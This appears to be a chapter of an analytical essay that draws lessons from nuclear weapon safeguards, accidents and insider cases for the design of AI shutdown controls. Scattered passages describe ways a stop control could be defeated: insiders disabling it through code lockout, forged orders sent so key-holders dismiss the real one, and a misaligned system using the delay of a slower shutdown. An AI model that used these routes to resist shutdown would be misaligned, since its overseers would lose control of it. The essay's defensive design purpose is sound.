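| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Blocks a socket, a circuit or a space that arming requires; with later models, two people could each know half the code |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles, which a crew works with a portable unit |
| Category B | Similar to A | Works from an aircraft cockpit; crews can check the code, change it or relock the weapon; later models limit wrong tries |
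| Category C | 6 digits | Limits wrong tries; may simply be a late version of B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, for unlocking different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Appears similar to D, with a longer code |

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. Someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours, so later PALs lock out the user after a set number of mistakes. With a limit of five, a guesser would have one chance in 2,000 against a four-digit code and one in 200 billion against a twelve-digit code.

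Lockout lets a soldier put a weapon out of service by deliberately entering wrong codes. With categories D and F, the weapon then has to go back to the factory. The designers could accept this because a disabled weapon is safe. Lockout would also suit a control that restarts an AI system after a shutdown. It would be dangerous on the control that stops the system, because an insider could disable that control by entering a few wrong codes just before the legitimate order arrived.

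An intruder might also ignore the code and wire around the switch. The earliest PALs were attached to the weapon's electrical circuits in places where this was fairly easy, so designers moved the lock deep inside, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. They later enclosed the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. Piercing the skin damages the weapon irreparably, so that it can no longer detonate. This was the self-disabling feature that Wiesner had lacked in 1962. In 1987 Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory would fail without the code.

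Maintenance staff are harder to guard against than thieves because their job gives them access to the drawings. Stevens raised this problem in the weapon laboratories' joint report, Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961). He thought the manuals and training courses, which described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail, were the critical weakness in any defence against deliberate misuse. For two thermonuclear weapons, he examined how much the manuals revealed and how many copies would circulate. Operators of an AI service face a similar problem, because engineers need documentation of the shutdown controls to repair them and a saboteur would find it just as useful.

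Command disablement is the PAL feature most like an AI shutdown. In the early 1960s, troops about to lose a weapon site were supposed to destroy the weapons with explosive charges fastened to the casings or, as a last resort, in a fuel fire. A 1960 Los Alamos study had already found that, with certain bomb designs, one exploding weapon could dangerously affect those next to it. Stevens later admired how efficiently troops rehearsed the procedure, but on reflection he was troubled by the damage that destroying many weapons at once would do. Category D and F locks let someone with the right code disable the weapon, and some of the methods are non-violent. An owner who has lost physical control of a weapon, or is about to, can then prevent whoever takes it from using it.

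The locks' circuits, the sensors in their tamper-sensitive barrier and the method of checking the code remain classified, although the number of digits, the locks' functions and the general idea of the barrier are public. Slides by Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, list the intended adversaries as enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original motivation for the locks. The United States has offered PAL designs to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, so the secrecy is presumably meant mainly to keep the designs from those without nuclear weapons. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the claim that nobody can bypass a modern PAL. The public version of Stevens's history also leaves out how some of the disputes ended.

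### Keeping accidents from setting off a weapon

Sandia National Laboratories' "never" requirement means that a weapon must not detonate because of accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. PALs deal with malice. Engineers developed separate devices for the other three causes, because an aircraft fire can melt a switch without anyone entering a code. A 1972 Sandia report, *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments*, defined the aim as preventing any nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT except in the prescribed circumstances of intended use. This requirement applies from the point in assembly when the nuclear parts can produce a yield until the weapon has been dismantled.

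Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, including the loss of two bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. None caused a nuclear detonation, but some exposed weapons to combinations of stress the designers had never considered. Sandia concluded that it could not keep designing against a list of known accidents and adopted three principles instead.

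Isolation means keeping stray energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. A metal barrier surrounds them, and each opening in it has a strong link, a switch built to stay open through crashes, lightning and other violent conditions. Incompatibility means that the signal that closes a strong link should be unlike anything the weapon might receive by chance. For example, Wolfgang says designers should avoid using 440-volt three-phase power as the signal because it is a common commercial supply. They instead use a unique signal, a long pattern of pulses that neither nature nor nearby equipment is likely to produce. Inoperability means that the weapon should break safely before its barriers fail, so a part it needs to detonate, called a weak link, is designed to fail first. Loeber's example is a capacitor made with Mylar, a plastic film that melts in a fuel fire.

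Suppose a truck carrying a weapon crashes and brings down a power line. The current may destroy an ordinary safety switch, but both strong links stay open because it does not match the signals that close them. If the truck then catches fire, the strong links will eventually soften and may let current through. The weak link must melt before that happens. Wolfgang compares the strong and weak links to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar left in the same fire.

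Entering the unique signal had its own version of the always/never dilemma. Sandia engineers found that having the operator type a few ordinary digits was unsafe, because an accident could too easily produce the same input, while having a person type all 24 binary digits was unreliable. They suggested that the operator insert a physical key that carried the pattern. An emergency stop for an AI system shuts something down instead of arming it, but a frightened operator must still be able to send the order quickly, and a faulty program must not send it by chance.

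The unique signal is usually unclassified. A pattern that anyone may know offers no protection against a thief, and it was never supposed to.

### Why Sandia kept safety and use control apart

Sandia insisted on separate hardware for the coded lock and the strong link, and assigned them to separate departments, even though both are switches that stay open until somebody or something closes them. According to Stevens, the main reason was timing. The strong link, a safety switch, should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, while the coded lock, which controls use, should close as soon as possible after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready. A single switch would close either too early for safety or too late for the crew.

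The fifth version of the B61 bomb, introduced in 1977, was the first weapon with the full set of strong and weak links. Its first years showed how operators could undo the improvement. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried some of the bombs on alert in Europe had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight, so either the loading crew had to send it on the ground or someone had to turn a bypass switch on the bomb's casing. Stevens argued that the crew should send the signal when it entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose the bypass, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two main safety features out of action. The people who had to keep the aircraft ready bypassed the strong link themselves, using a switch the designers had provided, without any enemy or traitor being involved.

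### One in a billion and one in a million

The numerical targets behind these devices date from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which set requirements for the weapon laboratories. Walske wrote that before a weapon receives its pre-arming signal, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash.

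Neither figure came from counting accidents. Earlier military analysts had tried to work out a tolerable rate by comparing nuclear accidents with ordinary peacetime disasters, but critics pointed out that this ignored how the public would react. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time, so a limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime meant roughly one chance in 33,000 that any of them would ever detonate by accident in normal conditions. If the limit had applied per year instead, the chance over a 30-year service life would have been about one in 1,100.

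Laboratories cannot test a one-in-a-million claim directly. Wolfgang estimates that a test would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons. A strict statistical test would need about three million trials without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a part fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes only about 3,000. Sandia therefore placed two strong links in series, each with a failure probability of one in 1,000 or less, and multiplied the probabilities to get one in a million or less. In normal conditions, a third switch with the same probability brings the combined figure to one in a billion.

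If one per cent of each strong link's failures came from a cause that also defeated the other, the combined probability would be about one in 90,000, more than ten times the limit. To guard against this, Sandia made the two links respond to different things. One needs a coded input from a person, and the other needs evidence of the right flight path. The weak link is there to deal with fire, the most obvious cause that could destroy both. These are good reasons to expect a very low probability, but they are not a measurement of it.

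An AI company could more easily adopt the method than match the numbers. If it tested its whole shutdown mechanism every week without a failure, it would need almost 58 years to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Testing the parts separately would be much faster, but the company would then have to argue, as Sandia did, that the parts do not share a cause of failure.

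### Two people, sealed codes and a vote

Controlling who may use a nuclear weapon takes more than devices inside it. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to act on it alone. Both people must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who just stands in the room does not count. The military services also screen both people for reliability. Many software companies already require a second engineer to approve a change, but this would not satisfy the nuclear rule if that engineer did not understand the code.

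A crew that receives a launch order must also decide whether it is genuine. Missile crews compare a code in the message with a sealed authenticator, a card kept in a safe with two locks, one for each officer. Because the card is sealed, an officer can't copy the code in advance without leaving a trace. This code shows that the order is valid. It is separate from the PAL code, which makes the weapon usable, and different people hold the two. PAL codes are held fairly widely at military headquarters, but not by the officers in charge of individual weapons. Authorisation codes are held much more tightly.

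The Minuteman, an American missile launched from underground silos, adds a vote among crews. Five launch control centres, each with two officers, share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. In each centre the officers must turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. If two centres send a launch command, the missiles launch. If only one does, the missiles launch when a timer runs out, unless another centre cancels the command first.

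The delay makes the rule stricter in peacetime than after an attack. Suppose one crew turns traitor while the other four are at their posts, and each of the four fails to cancel one time in ten. The traitors succeed only if all four fail, which happens once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent. If an attack has destroyed the other four centres, the surviving crew can still carry out a valid order alone, which a fixed 2-of-5 rule would prevent.

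AI key-holders could use the same arrangement for stop orders. In the earlier example with one corrupt holder out of three, that holder's silence raised the chance that a legitimate stop fails under a 2-of-3 rule to 0.19. If a single request stops the system after a delay unless somebody cancels it, silence can no longer block the stop, and the chance of failure falls to 0.01, which is the chance that both honest holders miss the order. The corrupt holder can still bring it back to 0.19 by cancelling, but only openly and under their own name. However, the chance of a malicious false stop rises from about 0.02 to about 0.03, because both honest holders may miss the request they should cancel.

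Voting does not stop a forged launch order that every crew believes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a prominent critic of American nuclear command, told Burr that two members of one crew could have composed a complete and valid launch order and sent it to all the strategic missile forces. The crews that received it would have checked the codes and turned their keys in good faith. The only remaining check would have been the two-person rule, which would have failed because both members of the sending crew were in the plot.

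The checks are also weakest on the president and late in a crisis. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to start a nuclear war without apparent cause. Authentication would only confirm that such an order was real. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American controls concentrate on the period before the president authorises any use, and that the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to keep the fighting limited.

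### The case for weapons that always work

People who resisted controls usually feared a specific failure. President Eisenhower's 1959 instructions, the first of the predelegations described earlier, guarded against the loss of the president, but a commander acting on them also needed weapons that would unlock. Donald Cotter, a Sandia engineer who helped develop the PAL and later became a senior Pentagon official, explained that keeping the codes in too many places would weaken control, while keeping them in too few would let an enemy destroy the codes and leave the weapons useless. The planners gave high priority to surviving an attack.

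In 1974 two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, began showing officials circuit boards that had burned in weapon accidents. They warned that a fire could set off a weapon's internal battery and arm the weapon, and they worried most about loaded bombers on the runway. Military officials told them there was already "enough safety". Burr reports that Cotter reacted to the briefing with hostility, although Sandia's documentary *Always/Never* says only that he found it sobering. The deployed weapons did not change for some years.

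During the 1980s the Navy turned down a less sensitive explosive for its new Trident submarine warhead. Weapon designers had recommended it because it was less likely to go off in an accident, but it was heavier, so each missile would have had a shorter range or carried fewer warheads. The Navy reviewed its handling procedures instead, but some experts thought dangers remained.

The best-known dispute concerns the Minuteman codes. In 2004 Blair wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set their launch locks to eight zeros because it feared that a real code would delay a launch in wartime. He recalled from his own service in the early 1970s that crews had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that the dials showed only zeros. He dated the first real codes to 1977. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman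 missile.

*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) corrected Blair on a different point. Blair had called the devices PALs, but a PAL blocks the arming of a warhead, while the Minuteman locks would have blocked the launch of the missile. Blair had first-hand experience and the Air Force has the records, but the technical orders that could settle their factual dispute are not public. The Air Force's denial is also narrower than Blair's complaint. If the missiles had no working code before 1977, it makes little practical difference whether the dials showed zeros, because control would have rested on the crews, their sealed authenticators and the vote between centres.

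If Blair was right, the locks were installed but the people in charge of them had chosen a setting that made them useless, and an inspector who checked only for installation would have missed the problem. An auditor of an AI shutdown mechanism would also have to check its current settings and test the controls, because an operations team that fears delay has the same motive to leave them open.

Britain relied openly on the discipline of its military. Kennedy's order put locks on the American warheads that British forces used, but it did not cover Britain's own weapons. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a key like that of a bicycle lock until the force retired the last of them in 1998. The government's scientific advisers had proposed coded locks in the 1960s, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest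 that senior officers might defy clear orders. The crew of a British missile submarine can still launch without a code from shore, although no officer can do it alone.

The appeal to honour had practical reasons behind it. A submarine on patrol may be out of contact for long periods, and an attack on London could destroy any code kept there. Nobody is likely to capture the boat, and no foreign troops have custody of its weapons, so the danger that had alarmed Agnew in Germany hardly exists at sea. For much the same reasons, the American navy long left its submarine missiles without PALs and relied on a launch procedure that involved most of the crew. It later added a coded control.

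Neither Britain nor the United States has had an unauthorised nuclear launch, so their records can't establish whether British discipline is enough or whether American locks were necessary. A traitor on a British submarine would have had to win over several shipmates who had trained together for years and would be at sea with him for months. An AI company whose key-holders work remotely, change jobs often and hold shares in the business would be relying on much weaker ties.

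## What recorded accidents and false alarms show

The best-documented of the accidents that led Sandia to develop strong links began over North Carolina late on 23 January 1961. A B-52 on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers flying around the clock, sprang a fuel leak and lost its right wing on the way back to base. Three of the eight crew died. As the aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. *Brush with Catastrophe* (Hancock, 2021) puts the yield of each at 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

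### Goldsboro, 1961

The two Goldsboro bombs had sealed pits, with the nuclear material permanently in place. In older weapons, the material stayed apart from the explosives until the crew armed the bomb. In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in a sealed-pit weapon "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed to four separate control mechanisms.

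To use a Mark 39 bomb, the crew had to pull out its safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. The pilot and another crew member also had to operate separate controls, which together sent a 28-volt signal to turn the bomb's arm/safe switch from "safe" to "arm". The rest was automatic once the bomb fell. Rods slid out of it and set off a pulse generator, which started a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. After the bomb had fallen a certain distance, a pressure switch closed and passed current to the arm/safe switch. If that switch was at "arm", the current went on to close another switch, which connected the firing unit to a high-voltage battery. The timer started that battery, and a contact in the nose fired the bomb when it hit the ground.

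| Step | Bomb 1 (parachute opened) | Bomb 2 (fell freely) |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Came out | Came out |
| Pulse generator and low-voltage battery | Worked | Worked |
| 42-second timer | Ran to the end | Ran for 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Started | Did not start |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Safe, but its dial showed "arm" |
| Nose contact | Crushed | Crushed |
| Firing unit | Not charged | Not charged |

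The pins came out only when pulled horizontally, and the designers had assumed that only the crew would do that. When the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled them the same way. The recovery team dug bomb 2's arm/safe switch out of the mud and found the dial at "arm", but Sandia's engineers showed that the impact had turned the dial and broken the contacts. The bomb had also hit the ground before its timer could start the high-voltage battery. In bomb 1, every step that did not depend on the arm/safe switch had taken place.

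In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo correcting a popular book about it. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013. As Bateman summarises it in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb, of which two did not work in the air and a third failed during the fall. That left what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have sent current down the arming line, and that the bomb could then have exploded. He concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert.

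Maggelet (2013), who co-wrote a history of nuclear weapon accidents, answers "Not at all" to the question of how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion. He argues that the crew needed at least 19 checklist steps to arm and drop a bomb, and that three safety switches still separated bomb 1's battery from its firing unit. He is right about bomb 2, but the count of three switches is misleading for bomb 1. Its high-voltage switch closed automatically if the arm/safe switch let current through, so one stray signal could have defeated both.

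The two sides also disagree about what earlier mishaps prove. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a Sandia engineer who said in an internal film that this kind of switch had operated by accident in some thirty incidents. Maggelet counts about three dozen, which he blames on damaged connectors, crew errors and faulty equipment, and replies that none of them charged a firing unit. But a bomb that stays on its rack never goes through the automatic steps that Bomb 1 had gone through. A nuclear explosion would have required the switch to operate by accident in a bomb that had also gone through those steps, and neither Jones nor Maggelet could calculate how likely that was.

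In January 1960 the authorities had already approved a fix, a new arm/safe switch that would also keep the low-voltage battery from starting, but nobody had fitted it to these two bombs. After the crash, the Air Force took all the unmodified bombs off alert. Seven weeks later another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying two bombs that did have the new switch. The low-voltage battery in one of them started anyway, probably because a short circuit in a cable had bypassed the switch. The bomb did not explode, but the case supports Jones's view that a crash could send current along paths the designers had not intended.

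If one maintenance program could supply the password, the confirmation and the log entry for an AI system's restart console, an auditor would repeat the mistake of 1958 by counting them as three safeguards.

### The false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) collected missile warnings inside a mountain in Colorado and passed them to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one belonging to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines and radars tracked the missiles themselves, so an error that caused a false reading in one kind of sensor was unlikely to cause one in the other.

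On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because somebody had fed data from a training scenario into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's investigative office, attributed the error to testing on the live system. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million.

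Before that centre opened, a second fault appeared. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the events of 3 June 1980. At 2.26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had detected nothing. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon received a separate warning of submarine-launched missiles.

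The cause was a chip, which GAO later priced at 46 cents, in the equipment that composed NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts filler messages to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own analysis was correct, but the messages it sent were wrong, and it had no display that showed them.

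Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the warnings were false. The sensors had reported no launch, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar also sent data straight to every post. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD, so they couldn't check it independently.

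The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after the NORAD commander confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat conference had started a procedure that was still running. Similarly, one cloud operator could still be carrying out a false order to stop an AI system after the others had heard that it was cancelled.

Three days later, engineers looking for the fault ran the live system in the same configuration. The false warnings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again.

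NORAD then made the line-check message look different from an attack warning, installed a display of its outgoing messages and added programs to compare what went into a message with what came out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's warning against the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO thought these measures should prevent a repeat of the June alarms. It recommended that the Defense Department support a planned replacement of NORAD's ageing computers and a reliable power supply. It also recommended exempting NORAD from a rule that made it use standard military computers too weak for its work.

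Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people had caught the machines' errors. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both descriptions fit the events, but the senators also asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Someone trying to keep an AI system running could exploit that weakness by sending several obvious forgeries before the genuine shutdown order, so that key-holders dismiss it as another forgery.

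### Hawaii, 2018: no second approval and no way back

On 13 January 2018, a night-shift supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during the change of shift. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so nobody was supervising the day shift when the call came. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". One warning officer later said he had heard that sentence and missed the rest. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. At 8.07, phones across the state received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

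The software let one person send the alert. The same mistaken man then answered the confirmation prompt, which had the same wording for tests and real alerts. Other officers on the shift had understood that the call was a drill, so requiring one of them to approve the alert would probably have prevented it. A second approval would have helped less if everyone had misheard the recording, because both approvals would then have shared a common cause of failure.

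The agency learned within about three minutes that there was no missile. At 8.12 the staff cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but didn't tell people who had already read it that it was false. Nobody had prepared a correction. The staff posted on social media, asked the federal emergency agency whether they could use the alert system to announce a false alarm, and then wrote the message. It went out at 8.45, 38 minutes after the alert. Federal investigators blamed the lack of safeguards as well as the officer's mistake. The agency introduced a two-person rule and a ready-made correction.

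Recovering from a false shutdown of an AI service involves telling people that the order was false and restarting the system. If declaring the order false also restarted the system, a compromised insider could undo a proper shutdown by calling it a mistake. A company could let one duty officer send hospitals and other customers a prepared notice that the order is in question, but still require several key-holders to approve the restart.

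### F.E. Warren, 2010: a link that failed without an attacker

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with a whole squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour. The squadron's five launch centres take turns querying each missile over a shared network. According to press accounts, a computer in one centre began transmitting out of turn, and the resulting noise caused more and more missiles to send error signals. The crews took the centres offline and restarted them one at a time. The Air Force later traced the fault to a circuit card that was not properly in place.

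The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft, through a separate radio link. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, was more worried that the crews could not have told during the outage whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles. The crews had also lost the usual means of cancelling another centre's launch command, and the voting arrangement depends on their being able to do so.

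One faulty card could disrupt all five centres because they shared a network, so having separate crews did not make them independent safeguards. A group of key-holders has the same weakness if they all send their approvals through one messaging service.

The missiles stayed in their silos while the link was down. An AI system that waits for an order to stop would have kept running, and its operators might have found the fault only when they tried to halt it. Under a permission-to-run design, the same loose card could have caused a false stop.

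### Chernobyl, 1986: when stopping made things worse

The operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, near the end of a test of the electricity supply. The button drove the control rods into the core. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons, slowing the chain reaction. Below it hung a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, there was water beneath the graphite. In the first few seconds of the shutdown, the descending graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up.

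This normally didn't matter, because enough rods were already partly inserted. That night the operators had withdrawn almost all of them to keep the reactor running at low power, which also made it unstable. As the power rose, cooling water boiled into steam, and in this type of reactor steam speeds up the reaction further. The rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the reactor exploded within about ten.

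Investigators still disagree about why the operators pressed the button when they did. The first Soviet account, in 1986, mostly blamed the operators for breaking rules. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier report to give the design much more weight, and they thought the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. Engineers had observed the same effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of this type in Lithuania, but the designers had not corrected it before the accident, and the Chernobyl operators did not understand the danger. Engineers later changed the rods on the remaining reactors and made them drop faster.

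The button had worked in ordinary conditions, so a routine drill would probably have found nothing wrong. Drills could also miss faults in an AI shutdown if engineers run them only when the system is idle. An agent moving a hospital's records between databases, for example, could leave both sets incomplete if it stopped halfway. Engineers need to test the shutdown during such operations, using copies of the systems that can safely fail. They may also need two procedures, one that finishes or reverses the current task before stopping the system and one that stops it immediately. The slower procedure gives a misaligned system more time to act, so the system should not decide which one is used.

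### What case reports cannot count

A designer can check a new mechanism for the interactions that these cases revealed without knowing how often they occur. Estimating their frequency is much harder. None of the 32 American weapon accidents mentioned earlier caused a nuclear detonation. If the accidents were all alike and independent, that record would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of detonation as high as about 9 per cent per accident, far above Sandia's limit of one in a million. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because some of the weapons had no nuclear core installed and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

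From January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, almost two a week. Four led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none to the last, which would have included the president. But Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of false data caused by computer faults. NORAD's spokesmen could only say that such errors might occur two or three times a year. Later testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events had continued after the repairs.

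Secrecy also distorts the sample, because outsiders learn only about accidents that someone chose to record and someone else agreed to release. Stevens, the Sandia safety engineer, wanted his history to circulate widely among government specialists, but the Department of Energy gave even his shortened version a higher classification (National Security Archive, 2022). He wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot ever be really known". Even people with clearances had incomplete records, since the Air Force at one stage stopped telling Sandia's engineers about every accident. Public lists of AI incidents have a similar gap when the company that suffered a failure decides whether to disclose it.

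### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte was more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had remarkably few accidents. The group credited backups, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first.

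Sagan tested both theories against the nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety*. He found more near misses than he had thought possible and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, although he had expected the more optimistic one to do so. One of his examples is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. It was patrolling above an early-warning radar station so that, if contact with the station failed, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack was the reason. If the bomber had hit the station, or a bomb had detonated, headquarters could have lost contact with both at once and mistaken the accident for an attack.

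Sagan also doubted that the military learned reliably from its mistakes. An official Strategic Air Command history from 1988 stated that its alert operation had no incidents until 1966, although the Goldsboro accident happened in 1961.

Defenders of the safeguards can point out that, over several decades, none of the tens of thousands of American nuclear weapons has ever detonated by accident. They can read Goldsboro as evidence for having several safeguards, since the bomb did not explode even though most of them failed. La Porte objected that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because La Porte's own group had described how unusually reliable organisations behave and had never promised that this behaviour would prevent every accident.

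Much of this dispute is about whether a near miss counts as a success or a failure, which depends on why the last safeguard held. At NORAD, the officers had a separate source of information that they could have used again the next day, which supports the defenders, at least for errors of that kind. At Goldsboro, the last safeguard was a type of switch that had already operated by accident on other bombs, so Sagan's emphasis on luck seems justified there.

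After a drill or a real emergency in which an AI system stopped only at the last attempt, the company can ask why the last control worked. If it worked because it was independent of the controls that failed, the company has some reason to rely on it. If it shared their weaknesses and happened to work that day, the company should investigate the event as a failed shutdown.

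## Cases in which trusted insiders blocked, bypassed or triggered a safeguard

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which people with legitimate access robbed, attacked or sabotaged the organisations that trusted them. Nuclear operators routinely tell one another about safety accidents but had no similar system for security incidents, so Bunn and Sagan took cases from armies, intelligence agencies, bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug makers, drawing partly on a 2011 workshop at Stanford. Bunn and Sagan (2017) reissued the guide in a book, *Insider Threats*, alongside longer studies of several cases. Like the accident reports, the collection cannot show how often safeguards fail.

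### Why organisations miss their own insiders

Organisations that regard their staff as an elite tend to assume that their own people will not betray them. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, one of them a personal favourite, assassinated her after her security chief had reorganised her protection to guard against attack from outside. Background checks encourage the same confidence, but they examine a person's past, and many insiders turn against their organisation after passing them. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

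Colleagues often see warning signs and do nothing. Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers in front of fellow officers for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His superiors kept writing him favourable reviews because removing him would have required a long and unpleasant procedure and he was about to transfer to another base. Two FBI-led offices each believed that the other was watching his emails to a foreign extremist.

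Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had done something beforehand that worried supervisors or colleagues. That is a percentage of known saboteurs, so it doesn't show how likely a worrying employee is to become one. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom will sabotage it, and 5 per cent of the others do something worrying each year. Managers who follow up every sign will look at about 50 innocent people to find the one future saboteur. That may be worth doing if following up means a conversation, but such signs would be a poor basis for dismissals.

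Insiders also know when a safeguard is off. Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff had to pass two radiation detectors on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive detector, so the staff switched it off. An insider planning a theft would have chosen a Thursday. An AI company that disconnects its shutdown controls during each weekly software release would give its staff the same opportunity.

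Insiders can also make tests of a safeguard misleading. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the security contractor told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses. The value of an unannounced shutdown drill likewise depends on secrecy, so the people who schedule it should gain nothing from a pass.

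Conspiracies among insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks at guarded sites, but no one in a survey of nuclear security specialists rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. A designer who plans for only one corrupt key-holder likewise assumes that insiders are unlikely to work together.

Some insiders say they mean well. A worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania allegedly put a virus into its control computer to show that security was poor and earn a reward for noticing. An engineer who thinks an AI company is reckless could cause a false stop for a similar reason, and a search for ties to criminals or foreign powers would not identify that person.

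### Screening people who work with nuclear weapons

The American armed forces have run the Personnel Reliability Program, the most thoroughly documented screening scheme, since the early 1960s. Its current manual is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). Before a person starts nuclear duties, investigators check their background, medical staff review their health records, and a certifying official, usually the unit commander, interviews them. The official considers dishonesty, mental illness, debts, unexplained wealth, crime, drugs and alcohol. Evaluation continues for as long as the person holds the post, and members must report problems in themselves and in one another.

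Besides launch crews, the programme covers the teams that maintain the codes for disabling a weapon, and people who could damage a part of the command network that has almost no backup. An AI company that copied it would screen the engineers who maintain the shutdown controls as well as the key-holders who approve an order.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the totals for sixteen years. The table gives a selection.

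| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

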